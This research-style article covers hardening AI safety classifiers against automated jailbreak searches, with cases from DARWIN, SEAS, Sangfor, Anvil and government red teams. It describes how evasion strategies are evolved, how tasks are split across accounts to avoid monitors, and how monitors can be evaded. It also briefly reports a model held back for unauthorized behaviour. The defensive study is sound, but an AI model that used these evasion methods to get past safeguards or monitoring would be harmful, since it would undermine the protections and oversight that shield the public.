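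Unrealistic tests can also rank detectors in the wrong order. MaMaDroid had the best published score, up to 0.99, partly because its developers tested it on a set of apps that was 86% malware. When the detectors were trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones, with a realistic share of malware, it came last of three. A detector based on deep learning did best over the two years, though DREBIN was ahead of it for the first few months. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

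Evasions found by search are at least as closely related to one another as natural malware samples are. Xu and colleagues produced 16,985 evasive variants for PDFrate from 72 sequences of mutations, about 236 variants per sequence. If they had split those variants at random, nearly every variant in the test set would have shared a mutation sequence with one in the training set. Data for safety classifiers needs to be split by date or attack family for the same reason.

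### Running a file and judging a text

The sandbox used by Xu and colleagues only had to check whether a variant still did what the original file had done, not recognise harm in general. Few people testing chatbots have that advantage. The team also considered a faster tool that recognised malicious code without running it, but found that such tools accept many variants that don't work. A model that grades a chatbot's answer is more like the faster tool, because it reads instructions without carrying them out.

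The sandbox made mistakes too. Of 9,688 files that appeared to contain network commands, only 1,414 showed any network activity when the sandbox opened them. This kind of error mostly discards working attacks, whereas a judge of text can also mistake failed attacks for working ones. A defender who hardens a classifier on those failed attacks teaches it to block harmless text.

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' example of a realistic attack on text, the program changed "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy". The review may still be negative, but its meaning has shifted, and no sandbox test can show whether a classifier that changes its verdict has made a mistake. The results for text are therefore less certain than those for malware.

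Searching for evasions in text avoids the difficulty of turning altered features back into a working file, because a program that rewrites prompts always produces something a person could send. The closest equivalent of a broken file is a prompt that passes the classifier but gets a useless answer. The harmful content of the reply most resembles a conserved feature, because the attacker needs it in some form.

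The malware comparison fits AI agents best, because a program can check an agent's actions much as the sandbox checked a file's network activity. A defender could use such checks to confirm evasions before training the classifier on them, then test the hardened classifier with a different search program.

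## Training classifiers on searched evasions without overfitting

The obvious response to an evasion is to train the classifier to block it. As the malware studies showed, a detector trained this way may stop the search it was trained against but still fail against another. Such a detector has overfitted, so it does well on examples like those in its training data and badly on others. Researchers have since trained safety classifiers against searches that keep changing. This helps, but the classifiers still miss many attacks of kinds they were not trained on.

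### Training against the worst attempt

Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average error. Attackers choose which attempts to make, so hardening aims at the attempt that works best:

```
choose the classifier θ that minimizes:  max over a in A of loss(θ, a)
subject to:  share of harmless requests that θ blocks ≤ c
```

Here A is the set of attempts the search can find, and the loss is high when the classifier allows an attempt that does serious harm. The search looks for the attempt in A with the highest loss and training reduces that loss, so researchers call this a min-max objective.

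Suppose attackers can choose among ten attack families. One filter stops 99% of attempts in nine of them and none in the tenth, while another stops 85% in all ten. The first filter has the better average, at 89%. But an attacker who knows the tenth family gets past it every time, whereas getting past the second filter takes about seven tries on average with any family. The min-max objective therefore favours the second filter.

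Without the limit c on the refusal rate, the best classifier would be one that blocks everything. A developer may need to set c very low. For example, the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of live queries.

Developers never solve this problem exactly, because nobody can list every possible attempt. The search finds some bad attempts but may miss worse ones. Developers also usually train on all the evasions found instead of only the worst, because the one that looks worst may be a judge's mistake.

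The usual penalty in training is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The penalty is 3.0 if the classifier gives an evasion a 5% chance of being harmful, and 0.05 if it gives a 95% chance. Missed evasions therefore have by far the most influence on training, but so do harmless texts that the judge has wrongly labelled as harmful.

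### One round of hardening

```
repeat:
    search:   run the attacker against the current classifier
    check:    confirm with a second judge that each find does harm
    label:    mark confirmed finds "block" and record their attack family
    match:    add harmless texts of similar style and subject, marked "allow"
    retrain:  use the new examples together with the old ones
```

The evolutionary search on the publisher's forum converged on posts that hint at the gardener's muddy boots and mention the colonel. Retraining the filter on those posts alone might simply raise the weight of the hint from 1 to 6.

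A better round would include evasions from the other two families, along with harmless posts about the boots, the gardener or the murder. Training on these posts could give weights of 3 for the name and the hint, 2 for "killer" and the colonel, and 0 for questions and the weather. The filter still blocks any post that scores above 4. Of the 64 possible posts, 36 reveal the murderer and 28 do not.

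| Filter | Evasions left | Harmless posts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 36 | 2 of 28 |
| Retrained on one family only | 1 of 36 | 8 of 28 |
| Retrained on three families and matched harmless posts | 0 of 36 | 4 of 28 |

The narrow correction still lets through the post that surrounds the gardener's name with a question and some chat about the weather. It also blocks seven of the eight harmless posts that mention the boots. The broader correction blocks the post with the weather chat and fewer of the harmless ones. It wrongly blocks only posts that mention both the gardener and his boots but not the crime.

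A filter that only adds up weights would produce at least four false positives if it caught every revealing post, while one that checked for a suspect and a crime together would make no mistakes. Real classifiers can learn combinations like this, but they need harmless examples that mention only a suspect or only a crime.

### What a classifier can learn by mistake

A classifier can learn to recognise the attacker model's writing style instead of the harm. In one of Tava's experiments, a trained attacker opened more than 80% of its attempts with the same four words. A classifier could block nearly all of those attempts by looking for that opening, but another attacker would be unlikely to use it.

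In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had each trained a chatbot together with its own attacker. A new attacker got harmful answers on 92% to 100% of its goals within 60 queries per goal. Overfitting to the old attackers may explain some of this, but the new attacker was also stronger than either of them.

A classifier can also overfit to one attack family, as the publisher's narrow filter did. More examples don't help much if they all use the same idea. Using standard reinforcement learning, Kwon and colleagues found hundreds of successful attempts but only three distinct attacks, so training on all of them would be closer to training on three examples than on hundreds.

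Mistakes by the judge are harder to notice because they can also affect the test. Suppose the publisher's judge marks 1,000 posts as revealing the murderer, but 200 of them only clear the gardener. On test posts labelled by the same judge, a filter that learned to block all 1,000 would score 100%, while a filter that made no mistakes would score only 80% and the publisher would reject it. A second judge that makes different mistakes can prevent this.

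The fourth kind of overfitting affects harmless users directly. If every role-play text in the training data is an attack, a classifier can label them all correctly by blocking all role-play. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found this pattern in a commercial classifier, which caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts in their test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones.

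To prevent this, Qi and colleagues disguised harmless requests with the same techniques as harmful ones and trained on both. Their classifier then let through 98.8% of the questions in PIQA, a set of questions about everyday practical tasks. It let through only 81.5% when they left out the disguised harmless requests, and 58.2% when they left out all harmless training examples. Both changes increased the share of harmful requests it caught, so a developer who measured only that share would have chosen a classifier that blocked many more harmless questions.

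### Why joint training can go in circles

In joint training, the attacker and the classifier take turns training against each other. This keeps the classifier from training on attacks it already stops, but each side can end up adapting only to the other's latest version.

Suppose the publisher's limit on false positives leaves three possible settings for the filter. The first is strict about boots and stops 90% of posts that hint at the boots but only 30% of posts that name the gardener. The second is strict about names and does the reverse, and a middle setting stops 70% of both. If the attacker currently writes about boots, training produces the first setting. The attacker then switches to names, retraining produces the second setting, and the attacker goes back to boots. After each retraining, the filter stops 90% of the current attacks, but only 30% once the attacker switches.

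Training on equal numbers of old and new attacks ends the cycle. Each strict setting then stops 60% of attacks on average, so training favours the middle setting, which stops more, and the attacker gains nothing by switching. It is also important to keep the old attackers and not just their saved attempts, because the attackers can write new attempts against the current classifier.

Developers can check for cycles by running every saved attacker against every saved version of the target. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAS* after training an attacker and a chatbot together for three rounds. The target was the chatbot itself, not a separate classifier. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the chatbot answered each one five times. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The researchers then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked,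 and the chatbot to prefer its safe answers over its unsafe ones. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded.

| Attacker in SEAS | Original chatbot | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

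The chatbot nearly always got better against each attacker from one round to the next. Each round of its training cut the success rate of the attacker it had just faced to between 15% and 25%, but the attacker's own training then brought the rate back above 50%. Testing the final chatbot only with the original attacker would have shown a success rate of 3%, even though the newest attacker succeeded 74% of the time.

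Diao and colleagues also wrote 300 harmless prompts in the aggressive style of the attacks. The chatbot wrongly refused fewer of these after each round, which suggests that it was not simply learning to refuse the style.

Training the chatbot in successive rounds seems to have helped. Attacks from the team's separate test set succeeded 7.0% of the time after three rounds, compared with 26.8% when the team trained the original chatbot once on the data from all three. They attribute the difference to each later round starting from a better chatbot.

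Joint training can also make the attacker lose techniques it learned earlier. LSA and MAGIC store most of what their attackers have learned in the attackers' weights, where Qi and colleagues argue that further training may overwrite it. Their own system keeps its techniques in a list instead.

### DARWIN's 95% and the attacks it had not seen

The attacker in DARWIN starts with 50 strategies for disguising a request and builds up to 200. It collects some from public sources and creates others by mutation and crossover. It keeps only new strategies that differ enough from the existing ones and work at least 80% of the time against a small language model. When an attempt fails, the attacker adds another strategy on top, usually one that has worked well in that position before.

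The classifier, which Qi and colleagues call a guardrail, reads only the user's request. They started with Qwen3Guard, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker tried up to 20 disguises per request, stopping if one made the classifier mislabel the request. Another model then removed disguised requests whose meaning had changed. Each round's training set had 500 examples, 90% of them harmless, and half of both the harmful and harmless examples were disguised. The 20 rounds included about 1,000 harmful examples in total, 500 of them disguised.

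The final classifier had an average recall of 95.0% on nine collections of harmful requests, where recall is the share of harmful requests that it blocks. Qwen3Guard had 84.7%, and the best of the other classifiers had 89.0%. Qi and colleagues also trained alternative versions with the same number of examples:

| Training method tested by Qi and colleagues | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
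| New attacks each round, with a fixed list of 100 or 200 strategies | 90.3% or 92.5% |
| Growing list, but no feedback from the current classifier | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

The last 2.5 points over the best fixed list are a modest gain for a more complicated system, and the team trained with a single random seed. But the total gain of 5.4 points over the fixed set of attacks halves the share of harmful requests that get through.

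These nine collections do not show how well the classifier handles new attack families. Qi and colleagues do not report separating them from the training data by family. Some, such as StrongREJECT, consist of plain harmful requests. JailbreakHub contains jailbreaks that people shared online, and DARWIN's attacker also gathers strategies from online discussions, so the two probably share some families.

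In a separate experiment, the team did keep whole families out of training. They set aside 30 strategies whose mechanisms differed from those of the training strategies, removed near-duplicates, partly by hand, and applied the strategies to 100 harmful requests. An early version of the classifier allowed 54% of the resulting prompts, a classifier trained with a fixed list of 50 strategies allowed 49%, and the version trained with the full list of strategies allowed 26%.

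Evolving the attacker therefore helped with held-out families, and much more than it did on the nine collections. But final recall on those families was 74%, 21 points below the headline figure. The true gap could be larger, because the test prompts didn't adapt to the classifier's responses, and Qwen3Guard's original training may have included some of the held-out families.

The results on harmless requests also vary with the test. The classifier passed nearly 100% of six standard collections, but these contain questions on school science, arithmetic and similar topics, which should be easy to classify. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, it passed 97.6% of one collection and 80.0% of another. That was better than any rival, but the classifier still blocked one in five requests in the second collection.

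### Starting from failures in live traffic

A search can produce evasions that no one would use. The Chinese security company Sangfor instead updates its classifier in response to attacks and harmful requests that got past it in customers' traffic. Ming and colleagues describe the system, which has been in the company's product since April 2026.

An update begins when Sangfor's staff confirm a new kind of failure and supply at least 30 examples. If the failure is a new disguise, a language model works out rules for rewriting text in that style, then applies them to harmful and harmless requests that Sangfor has already labelled. The new training data therefore covers all ten of the company's categories of harm, even if the examples came from only one. If the failure involves a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, the model writes similar harmful requests and harmless ones on the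 same subject, such as requests about discouraging gambling. Each update produces about 4,000 texts.

The current classifier then labels each text eight times. The system keeps every text that the classifier mislabelled at least once or labelled with low confidence, plus a quarter to half as many easy ones. It keeps proportionally more easy texts with the label that the classifier already handles well, so that the classifier does not overcorrect. For role-play, this cut the false-positive rate from 67% to 1.7%, while recall stayed near 98%.

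Each update retrains the classifier from its original base model on all the data kept so far, which preserves its defences against earlier threats. The new version is deployed only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 is the measure used for the malware detectors, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ming and colleagues tested every version on six threats, including those it had not yet trained on. The results show unusually clearly how much training on one threat helps with another.

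| Threat tested by Ming and colleagues | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
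| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier was trained on requests disguised in mathematical notation last. Five earlier updates for other threats had raised its score on these requests by about 11 points, and a single update for the requests themselves added another 28. The other threats show the same pattern. Training on one threat therefore helped only a little with the next, but the classifier kept nearly everything it had learned.

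An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples were weak in that language. Thirty examples are enough only if a language model can produce good variations on them.

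The method also depends on detecting the failure. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which finds prompts that differ statistically from normal traffic and retrains on them. AdaptiveGuard never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because the requests looked ordinary, and it scored only 18.8 on the claims about territory. Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation's meaning is from the training data, and alerts staff when at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster. It also relies on customers to report problems.

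Some other developers also use live failures. Anthropic has improved its other classifiers with help from Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment method, in which Claude judges its own conversations. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm every new threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise send misleading traffic and have the classifier train on it.

### Test data that exposes overfitting

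How a developer splits evasions between training and testing can change the result more than the training method does. Suppose a search on a publisher's forum finds 1,000 evasions, 100 from each of ten families. The publisher trains a filter on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200.

| How the publisher divides the posts | Test posts blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 192 of 200 | 96% |
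| Eight families for training, two for testing | 140 of 200 | 70% |

As in the malware tests, the random split measures only how well the filter handles variations on known attacks. The 70% figure is a better estimate of its recall on a new family of attacks. If each try has the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get past the filter at least once 34% of the time when recall is 96%. When recall is 70%, that rises to 97% of the time.

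Two held-out families are too few for a reliable estimate, because the filter might block 95% of one and 45% of the other. The publisher could get a result for all ten families by training five filters, each with a different pair left out. Even then, the sample would be ten families rather than 1,000 independent attacks. The result also depends on how families are defined, and Qi and colleagues sensibly grouped attacks by how they work instead of how they are worded.

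To check for overfitting to style, developers can test a classifier on attempts from a generator (an attacker model or program) that they left out of training. Ming and colleagues did this by recreating published attacks that used the same three kinds of disguise as their training data. The final classifier scored 94.0 on recreated attacks in classical Chinese, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on mathematical notation. These scores are one to five points lower than those for Sangfor's own traffic, a much smaller drop than between families.

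The developer should also test the classifier on evasions from after the training period, as Pendlebury and colleagues did for malware. In all of these splits, descendants of the same original prompt have to stay on the same side.

Even a well-chosen test set becomes less reliable when a developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose 50 versions of a classifier all have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 85% on a 338-question test by luck. A sealed set, which nobody uses until they have chosen the final version, avoids this inflated score.

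Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, used this design when they had an AI agent spend 12 hours improving the safety of a small model. The agent could test its ideas on 338 questions any number of times, but another 337 were withheld until it had committed to a final version. Both sets came from the same two public collections, so the withheld set could expose a version that had scored well by chance, but it didn't test the model on a new kind of question.

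Reports on these tests should give the false positive rate alongside recall, both measured at the threshold the developer plans to use. Measuring a low rate takes many harmless requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, a test with 10,000 would usually find between one and ten false positives, for an estimated rate of 0.01% to 0.10%. With 200,000 requests, the estimate would usually be between 0.04% and 0.06%. The developer also needs a separate test with harmless requests that resemble the attacks, because ordinary traffic may contain too few of them to show that a classifier blocks most harmless role-play.

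### A new attack after every static test

Held-out families are still recorded attacks, and a real attacker would respond to the new classifier. Qi and colleagues found that the original Qwen3Guard blocked 98.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection. But when DARWIN's attacker could rewrite the same requests and react to the classifier's decisions, it got 99.7% of them past Qwen3Guard within 60 queries each, and needed fewer than three on average.

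The 99.7% figure covers prompts that the classifier labelled safe and a judge considered unchanged in meaning. The team did not check whether a chatbot would have given harmful answers to them, so some may not be full evasions. Still, the classifier's static score of 98% did not mean that it would be hard to evade.

A static test is still useful as a quick first check. If the classifier passes, the developer should start a new search against it, with an attacker that did not supply its training data. The developer should also do this after an urgent repair, such as Anthropic's patch for Fable 5. Outside testers, such as the government teams that work with Anthropic, could provide the new attacker.

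### Anvil's library of earlier attacks

A full search takes too long to run after every small change to the safeguards, so Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions for Anvil, its agent-run search, to compare classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, according to 智东西. Each session pairs a task with a strategy that had worked before. A test with the library took three hours instead of about a day and ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order as a full search.

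Anvil probably starts each session from a known strategy and adapts it rather than replaying it word for word, since it needed thousands of requests before half the sessions succeeded against the newer classifiers. If so, the library is a compromise between a static test and a full search, because Anvil doesn't have to spend time finding a promising idea but can still respond to the classifier.

With only 79 sessions, the library is better at detecting large changes than small ones. If half the sessions succeed against one classifier and 60% succeed against another, the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reported threefold increases in requests, which are much easier to distinguish from noise.

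The library also becomes less informative as the classifiers improve. Its strategies come from successes against earlier versions, so a new classifier can look stronger than it is because nobody has yet searched for its weaknesses. Training on attacks from the library makes this worse, because developers may close all 79 routes while leaving others open. Once no session succeeds, they can no longer use the library to tell which of two classifiers is better.

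Anthropic could check for this by occasionally running a full search on several recent versions and comparing the resulting ranking with the library's. It would need more than three versions, because two unrelated measures would rank three versions in the same order one time in six. If the rankings disagree, Anthropic would need to add strategies from the latest search to the library and rerun the older classifiers on it, since their previous results would no longer be comparable.

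## Using search results beyond retraining

Anthropic can use Anvil's library to rank versions of its classifiers, but the ranking doesn't establish whether the best version is good enough to launch with. A search can inform that decision whether or not it finds anything. Its logs also show what an automated attack looks like from the defender's side, which makes real attacks easier to catch.

### Which finds should delay a launch

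A developer that finds a serious evasion shortly before a launch can widen the safety margin, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, or release the model only to selected customers, as it did with Mythos 5, instead of postponing the launch. A delay makes most sense when the evasion works on a whole class of serious harm, a real attacker would have the resources to find it, and no temporary fix would block it.

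Developers and governments can easily disagree about how to respond to a particular jailbreak. Anthropic promises to start deploying fixes immediately for the worst jailbreaks on its draft severity scale, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids. It also notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it already knew that British testers could get the kind of help from the model that later led the US government to act.

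Withholding a model also hurts people who would have used it for defence. A Scientific American article about the Fable 5 suspension gives the example of Mozilla, which used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150. Without the model, some of those flaws would have stayed unfixed for longer.

Two developers announced delays to new models in autumn 2026. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behaviour. A search for ways past a safety classifier might not reveal this problem, because the model can misbehave without anyone attacking it. In November, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen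 safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### What a search that found nothing is worth

Suppose the publisher of the detective novel tests the forum's filter with 1,000 posts that reveal the murderer, and the filter blocks them all. If each post had the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The publisher can look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

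```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

When 1,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, by the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a search of this length would have found at least one evasion more than 95% of the time.

A clean search of 1,000 posts can't rule out a success rate of 0.3%, at which an attacker who sent another 1,000 posts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of getting any through, the publisher would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

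The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three would put the upper bound at about one success in 66,000 attempts. But the attempts were not independent, because a tester who has an idea tries many versions of it. If the publisher's 1,000 posts came from ten attack families, and all the posts in a family had the same result, they would count as only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 0.3%.

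An adaptive attacker also learns from failures, so the chance of success changes during the search. An agent might spend 2,000 posts working out what the filter reacts to and then get nearly every post through. Stopping the search just before that point would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate.

The bound also does not apply to a different attacker. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage cascade without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of one in 190,000 on their success rate. Expert red-teamers with automated tools still found some. The experts used different methods, so the bounty hunters' failures were weak evidence of the experts' chances.

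If a search finds no serious weakness in a classifier, how much this should reassure the developer depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier has a serious weakness. If the search finds such weaknesses 90% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to 9%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. The developer can estimate the search's detection rate by running it with the same budget against older classifiers with known weaknesses, although the weaknesses left in a newer classifier are probably harder to find.

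Even a thorough search provides little evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Watching for the search itself

Automated searches leave a long record of requests. In Anthropic's test of the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, Anvil sent about 132,000 requests in 649 sessions, or roughly 200 per session, according to 智东西. The human experts sent about 2.04 million. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't detect that a request is the latest of 200 variations.

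Counting blocked requests per account can reveal an automated search. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests at random. An honest user who sends 200 requests has about a one in 14 million chance of at least five blocks, while a search program that has half its requests blocked would reach five after about ten requests.

Wrongful blocks affect some users more than others. If a classifier blocks 5% of a security engineer's requests because their work looks suspicious, they have a 97% chance of at least five blocks in 200 requests. A monitor that counts blocks therefore also has to consider what the requests have in common and how they change after each block. Even that evidence can mislead, since an engineer whose legitimate request is blocked will probably reword it and try again.

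Reviewing requests together can also clear innocent users. Anthropic found that its nuclear safeguards flagged some harmless discussions of current events. A second system correctly classified these as harmless because it reviewed several flagged conversations together and so had more context.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat leading deployed classifiers. The institute advises defenders to monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many interactions, and to use several layers of defence. It warns that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because a search program can adapt to them. Banning accounts after repeated flags is a simple form of batch monitoring. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but ordinary accounts would probably have been banned.

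Monitoring also helps against attackers who split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent, as Anvil did in some of its cybersecurity tests. An attacker can spread those parts over several accounts, so the operator has to compare requests across accounts as well as within them. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates such patterns across many users with little or no human involvement. It will start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

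Self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation after replying, could supply the data for such a system. Each assessment records the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused and a one-sentence explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that the assessment takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. The one-sentence explanations would be much easier to group and compare than full conversations.

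To connect a request with one from last week, an operator has to keep some record of both, but some customers don't want their data stored. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Anthropic is also working on its data retention practices for some future models, for safety reasons. An operator that keeps less data will find it harder to recognise a search spread over months.

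Monitoring also fails if it doesn't receive the records. Constantin reports that the setting that kept Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers from blocking contractors' requests for 11 months also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. Investigators later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

A defender can test its monitoring by running its own search from ordinary accounts without warning the people who watch the traffic. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, when the nuclear classifier flagged test prompts from some of the company's red-teamers, who didn't know it was already running on live traffic. The failed attempts in a search's logs can also give the monitor examples of what an attack looks like before it succeeds. However, an attacker who develops an evasion on another model and sends only the finished version will leave almost no failed attempts to detect.

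An operator that detects a search has to decide how openly to respond. Closing the account alerts the attacker, while secretly giving worse answers would make the feedback to the search program unreliable. Anthropic took the second approach for a different purpose when it placed hidden limits on Fable 5, which critics called sabotage. The company had expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

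### Safeguards on the attacker's model

An attacker also needs a model to run an automated search, and that model's own safeguards can block the search. When Anthropic left these safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, and 85% of those blocks came at the first request.

A 97% block rate would not by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each session had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 sessions. The barrier is much stronger if the company notices the blocked sessions and closes the account, so its strength depends partly on the monitoring described above.

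Openly released models weaken the barrier because anyone can download them, train away their refusals and run them with no company watching. Their developers can't take them back once people have copies. Franco used a model like this to attack Claude. Skye and Eam began their defensive training experiment with a publicly available version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals someone had already removed.

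Anvil succeeds more often with stronger versions of Claude, so for now, attackers who rely on open models may search less effectively than a developer using its own best model. But the developer's advantage shrinks whenever someone releases a better open model, and attackers can run that model for as long as they like.

Safeguards also hinder outside defenders. Skye and Eam excluded biological and medical questions from their tests to avoid triggering safeguards, so their experiment left out some of the most serious risks. Giving vetted researchers less restricted models would help, but the developer would then decide who gets to test its claims.

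### Bounties, government testers and contests

Automated search can't yet replace people, who still use strategies that Anvil's sampled attacks lacked. Bug bounties attract many people with different ideas, and they can continue after a launch, when attackers are working on the same system. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

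If a bounty receives no reports, the operator can't easily tell whether skilled people tried and failed or worked on something more profitable. Bounty hunters may also be less capable than the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic gave this as a reason to automate red-teaming in an earlier version of its roadmap, since the company might one day face state-sponsored groups with large teams.

Government testers can bring knowledge of espionage and weapons that most bounty hunters lack, and they often get much better access. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early prototypes of its classifiers, details of known weaknesses and direct access to classifier scores. It also provided versions of its models with different levels of protection, so the testers could develop an attack on an unguarded model and then adapt it to each added layer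 of defence. They could also grade the answers that got past the defences by comparing them with the unguarded model's answers.

One of the government teams' universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single weakness. The teams also built an automated system that started with a weaker jailbreak and improved it until it was universal. This is a sensible way to combine human and automated search, because people supply an idea the program might not have had and the program tries far more variations than a person could.

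Much of this government testing is voluntary. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. In September 2026, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. The institute did test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched that November, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

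Public contests let people attack several companies' models under the same rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week. The agents worked in simulated environments, so a successful attack did no real damage.

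Contests can show large differences between models. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, participants often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually took many hours to break. Skilled participants could still break most of them within about a day.

They also find talented people a company might not think to hire. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But testing agents requires more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has added beginner challenges and training certificates to attract more.

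Opening tests to more people also makes it harder to keep attackers out. About 50,000 Anthropic contractors had access to its models without the biological weapons filters, and many of the outside firms that vetted them had weak screening. According to Constantin, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of these firms. Gray Swan uses only guarded models in its public contest. Its private tests sometimes include unguarded models, but participants are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements.

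### The dispute over publishing search methods

A developer can't test its system against a search method it doesn't know about. Publishing a method gives smaller companies and independent researchers the same tests as the large laboratories, and lets others improve it. Skye and Eam published their defensive experiment, inspired by Anvil, within a week of Anthropic's announcement.

Publishing a technique makes it easier for attackers to obtain, which can raise its rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

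Anthropic points out that security researchers have long considered responsible disclosure beneficial, because knowing what to fix helps defenders more than the same report helps attackers. This argument works well for a specific vulnerability that the developer can repair before publication. It is weaker for a search method, which may find another evasion after the developer blocks the first.

The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated attack before publication, and both developed countermeasures. It then published the general method but withheld the code, the successful prompts and some details of the algorithm. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. Withholding this material should therefore slow attackers considerably, but it will also slow small developers that want to test their own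 classifiers.

Secrecy also makes claims hard to check, whether they come from a developer or a government. IT Pro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports Anthropic's complaint that the US government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak when it restricted Fable 5. Outsiders have a similar problem with Anthropic, which removes some details of its protections from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and oversight trust can read the complete version.

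Developers could publish more without giving attackers a working program. A report could include the query budget, the grading rules, the number of distinct attack families and the results on older classifiers. Independent evaluators could inspect the prompts and code in private. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.
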